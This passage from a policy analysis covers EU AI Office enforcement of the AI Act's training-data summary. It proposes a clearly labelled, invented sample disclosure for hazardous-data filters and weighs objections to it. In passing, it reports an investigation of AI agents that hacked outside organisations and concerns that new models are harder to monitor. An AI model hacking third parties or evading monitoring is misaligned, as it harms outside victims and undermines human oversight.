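In the Explanatory Notice, the European Commission says that the AI Office may verify whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and may request corrections. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million and €3 billion for one with a turnover of €100 billion.

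When it supervises the summary, the AI Office does not assess the training data work by work or check whether a provider used specific content. This limit makes most sense for copyright, since a model may have learned from millions of protected works. But it also means nobody will use this procedure to find out whether a particular collection of hazardous papers stayed in the data.

The AI Office could require an entry from a provider that left the illegal content field blank. If a provider wrote that it "may" have used four methods, the Office could reasonably ask which ones it did use. It has nothing to correct if a provider doesn't mention a filter for legal material, because the template doesn't ask about such filters. But if a provider used the optional field to describe a filter it never ran, the entry would breach the requirement to report accurately and in good faith.

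To establish such a breach, the AI Office would need its wider powers. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that it can demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, evaluate a model itself under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. According to WSGR Data Advisor, it can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in serious cases. The first two powers together would help the AI Office check a filter, because it could test the model and also read the records of what the provider removed, which outsiders usually can't see.

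With access, the AI Office could confirm that a classifier ran as described and still have no agreed standard for judging whether the classifier's definition of "hazardous" was broad enough. Martino Lena argues that providers still largely decide for themselves what "safe" means and when they have tested enough.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if these fail. Its first formal requests, sent on 24 August, were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company then risks a fine for not responding.

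Press coverage can leave the impression that dozens of companies had to answer questions about safety. The headline of Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), published on 1 September, mentions requests to dozens of companies after a series of incidents. But the original report, which Euractiv published on 26 August after interviewing Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, describes two separate sets of requests:

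| | Copyright requests | Safety and security requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | More than 30 companies | Some developers of the "most advanced" models |
| How the Commission chose them | They hadn't published the training-data form or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright | It left out some providers with which it was already in close contact |
| Subjects | How they comply with EU copyright rules | Preventing theft of models, access for outside evaluators, responses to outside safety advice, monitoring of use after release |

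The requests to more than 30 companies were therefore about copyright, not safety, and as Euractiv describes them, neither set included questions about hazardous data. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties under Article 55. Those duties include reducing risks, so a provider that relies on filtering could describe it in its answers.

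Since then, safety incidents have attracted most of the attention. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

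The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office also has hacking incidents to investigate, and some summaries are apparently still missing, so it is unlikely to prioritize checking filters that providers don't have to mention in the summary.

An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises, calls on the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. The signatories include The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers tell it, because the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. Their examples are computing power and evaluation results, but claims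 about filtering also depend on the company's word.

The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on models. A reader who can't find a summary could use the complaint tool. The whistleblower tool may be more useful for checking filtering, since an employee is most likely to know that a filter skipped a dataset.

### Proposals for a better form

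Before the Commission wrote the template, campaigners had proposed one that covered hazard filters. *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024), written for Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation, proposed that providers describe how they removed data such as duplicates, outliers and "potentially harmful content". Providers would have had to give enough detail for readers to understand why and how they used each method, and to explain how the processing might have changed the data.

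Under the proposal by Warso and colleagues, a provider that removed lawful text about weapons could not easily have left the removal out of its summary. The same was true under the "unwanted content" entry in the Commission's outline of January 2025. But Warso and colleagues didn't ask for the amount removed, the filter's error rates, exceptions or tests of the resulting model. The Commission adopted their categories of data sources and their coverage of every training stage, as Open Future points out, but required much less detail.

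The AI Accountability Lab's recommendations are mainly about making summaries easier to find and use. Blankvoort and colleagues advise providers to state explicitly when a field doesn't apply and put the required information in the summary itself instead of sending readers elsewhere. They suggest that the AI Office add more structured questions, explain what each field should contain, test the fields with the people meant to use them, and host all the summaries on a central portal.

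None of these recommendations is about hazardous data. The template could include a yes-or-no question on whether the provider filtered its training data for hazardous material that is legal to publish. Readers would then no longer have to guess what an empty box means, though a yes would not show that the filter worked.

The Commission is already trying some of these ideas on another AI Act form, the template for assessing effects on fundamental rights. It has invited organisations to test a draft and plans to turn the final version into an automated online tool. Similar tests would suit the training summary. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) compares data disclosures to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on what makes disclosure effective.

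Other critics want companies to disclose their reasoning as well as their data. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that transparency rules won't produce accountability while the practices, standards and reasons behind AI systems stay hidden. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of safety decisions, which would make companies' choices visible without telling them what to choose. For a filter, the company would explain why it chose its definition and threshold, which a description of the method alone leaves out.

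#### Can the Commission change the template?

In the Explanatory Notice, the European Commission commits to monitoring how the template works and reviewing it where necessary, in light of experience and changes in technology. It allowed for a review before enforcement began, but the summaries that providers filed in August 2026 still had the sections of the July 2025 version. In September the Commission opened a consultation on copyright. According to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026), its four subjects are AI's use of protected works, online piracy, payments to musicians and producers, and scientific research, so safety filtering isn't included.

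A mandatory field on hazardous data could face a legal challenge. The duty applies only to content used for training, but the illegal content field already covers removed material, so this limit probably doesn't rule out the new field entirely. The summary's focus on individual rights would be a bigger obstacle. A voluntary yes-or-no question would largely avoid both problems, and the Commission could add it without amending the Act.

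### A sample entry for the optional field

Providers can give all seven facts in the optional field of the current form. In the example entry below, the provider, the model and every figure are invented.

| Fact | Illustrative entry for "Example-1" |
|---|---|
| Hazard definition | Text that gives practical help with making or spreading biological or chemical weapons, even if it is legal to publish. We did not filter for nuclear or radiological weapons. |
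| Training stages covered | All text in pre-training and post-training, including synthetic text. We did not filter images. |
| Method and threshold | A word list flagged documents, and a classifier then scored them. We set the threshold to remove no more than 0.5% of pre-training documents. |
| Error rates | Experts read 5,000 random documents from those we removed in pre-training and judged 12% to be hazardous. They read 20,000 random documents from those we kept and found no hazardous ones. |
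| Amount removed | 0.4% of pre-training documents (0.7% of tokens) and 0.1% of post-training documents. |
| Exceptions | We exempted one licensed collection, which supplied 2% of pre-training tokens, because customers rely on it. The classifier is less reliable in languages that account for 5% of documents. |
| Tests of the resulting model | On WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, where guessing scores 25%, Example-1 scored 36%. A smaller model scored 31% with the filter and 42% without it. Further training on 50 million tokens of related text raised the filtered model to 40%. With relevant papers in the prompt, the filter made no measurable difference. |

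This is about 200 words, less than the code recommends for data curation alone. It is also enough for a reader to estimate how much the filter missed:

- Hazardous documents removed: 0.4% × 12% = 0.048% of the corpus.
- Hazardous documents kept: at most about 0.015% of the corpus, with 95% confidence, because the experts found none in 20,000.
- Share caught: at least 0.048 ÷ (0.048 + 0.015) = 0.76, or roughly three quarters.

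The estimate depends on the experts recognising hazardous text. The figures also show that 88% of the documents the filter removed were harmless. A reader can work all this out without knowing the size of the corpus.

### Three objections to the sample entry

#### Trade secrets

The sample reveals very little to competitors about a provider's filtering methods, which the provider might want to protect as commercially valuable. It leaves out the word list, the classifier, the exact threshold and the size of the corpus. It is widely known in the industry that developers filter data with keywords and classifiers, and the template mentions both. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that it had reused a CBRN filter for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half.

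The objection is stronger for exceptions, because naming an exempt licensed collection would reveal a business deal that the template lets the provider keep private. The sample therefore gives only the collection's share of the data. None of this is a good reason to withhold the details from the AI Office, which must protect trade secrets.

#### Pointing misusers to what was removed

A description of the removed material might help someone look for it elsewhere. This risk is small at the sample entry's level of detail, because a person who wants a biological weapon already knows that biology is the relevant subject. The entry omits the word list, the removed documents and their sources, which would be much more useful to such a person.

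Disclosing weak points in the filter needs more care. If a provider publicly named the languages in which its classifier works badly, it would tell people where hazardous text was most likely to have got through. It can instead publish the share of the data affected and name the languages to the regulator.

Anyone who has a model's weights can test how quickly further training restores the knowledge, and researchers have already published estimates of how much training this takes for other filtered models. Reporting the result may therefore be less risky than it seems, and reporting it would also warn people who might otherwise trust the filter too much.

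#### The burden on small firms

Reading the sample's 25,000 documents at one a minute would take about 420 hours, or more than ten weeks of full-time work. Training two smaller models for comparison would add to the cost. A large developer could easily afford this, but a start-up might not be able to.

A small firm could read fewer documents and make a weaker but equally honest claim. If its experts read 3,000 of the documents it kept and found nothing hazardous, the upper limit would rise from 0.015% to 0.1%. With the other figures unchanged, the firm could then say only that its filter caught at least about a third of the hazardous documents. A firm that used a public dataset filtered by someone else could link to that dataset's documentation, and one that didn't filter could say so in a sentence.

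EU rules already make allowances for small and medium-sized companies, which list fewer crawled websites in the summary and may give less detail in their Model Reports. The burden of completing the full entry is a good reason not to make it mandatory for everyone, particularly with fines of up to €15 million, but it is a weak reason for a large provider to leave the field empty.

### What to publish and what to show only to the regulator

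| Fact | Suitable for the public | Only for the AI Office or an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard definition | The subjects covered, in general terms | The full labelling rules, with examples |
| Training stages covered | Every stage the filter covered or missed | Logs showing that the filter ran on each dataset |
| Method and threshold | The type of filter and how the provider chose the threshold | The word list, the classifier and the exact threshold |
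| Error rates | The rates and the number of documents checked | The documents that the experts labelled |
| Amount removed | Percentages for each stage | Counts for each dataset, and the removed documents |
| Exceptions | The share of the data and the reason | The names of the datasets and languages |
| Tests of the resulting model | Scores, comparisons and the amount of further training | Dangerous test questions and the details of successful attacks |

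Readers could use the public column to judge whether a claim is plausible, but the regulator needs the other column to check whether it is true. The logs matter most for this check because they would show whether the provider applied the filter to this particular model.

The AI Office's inspectors could examine a sample of the removed documents on the provider's own computers and take away only their findings. If the Office kept copies, it would create a central archive of material that many providers considered too dangerous for their models, which would be an obvious target for theft. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside leading AI companies. Such teams would be well placed to carry out these inspections.
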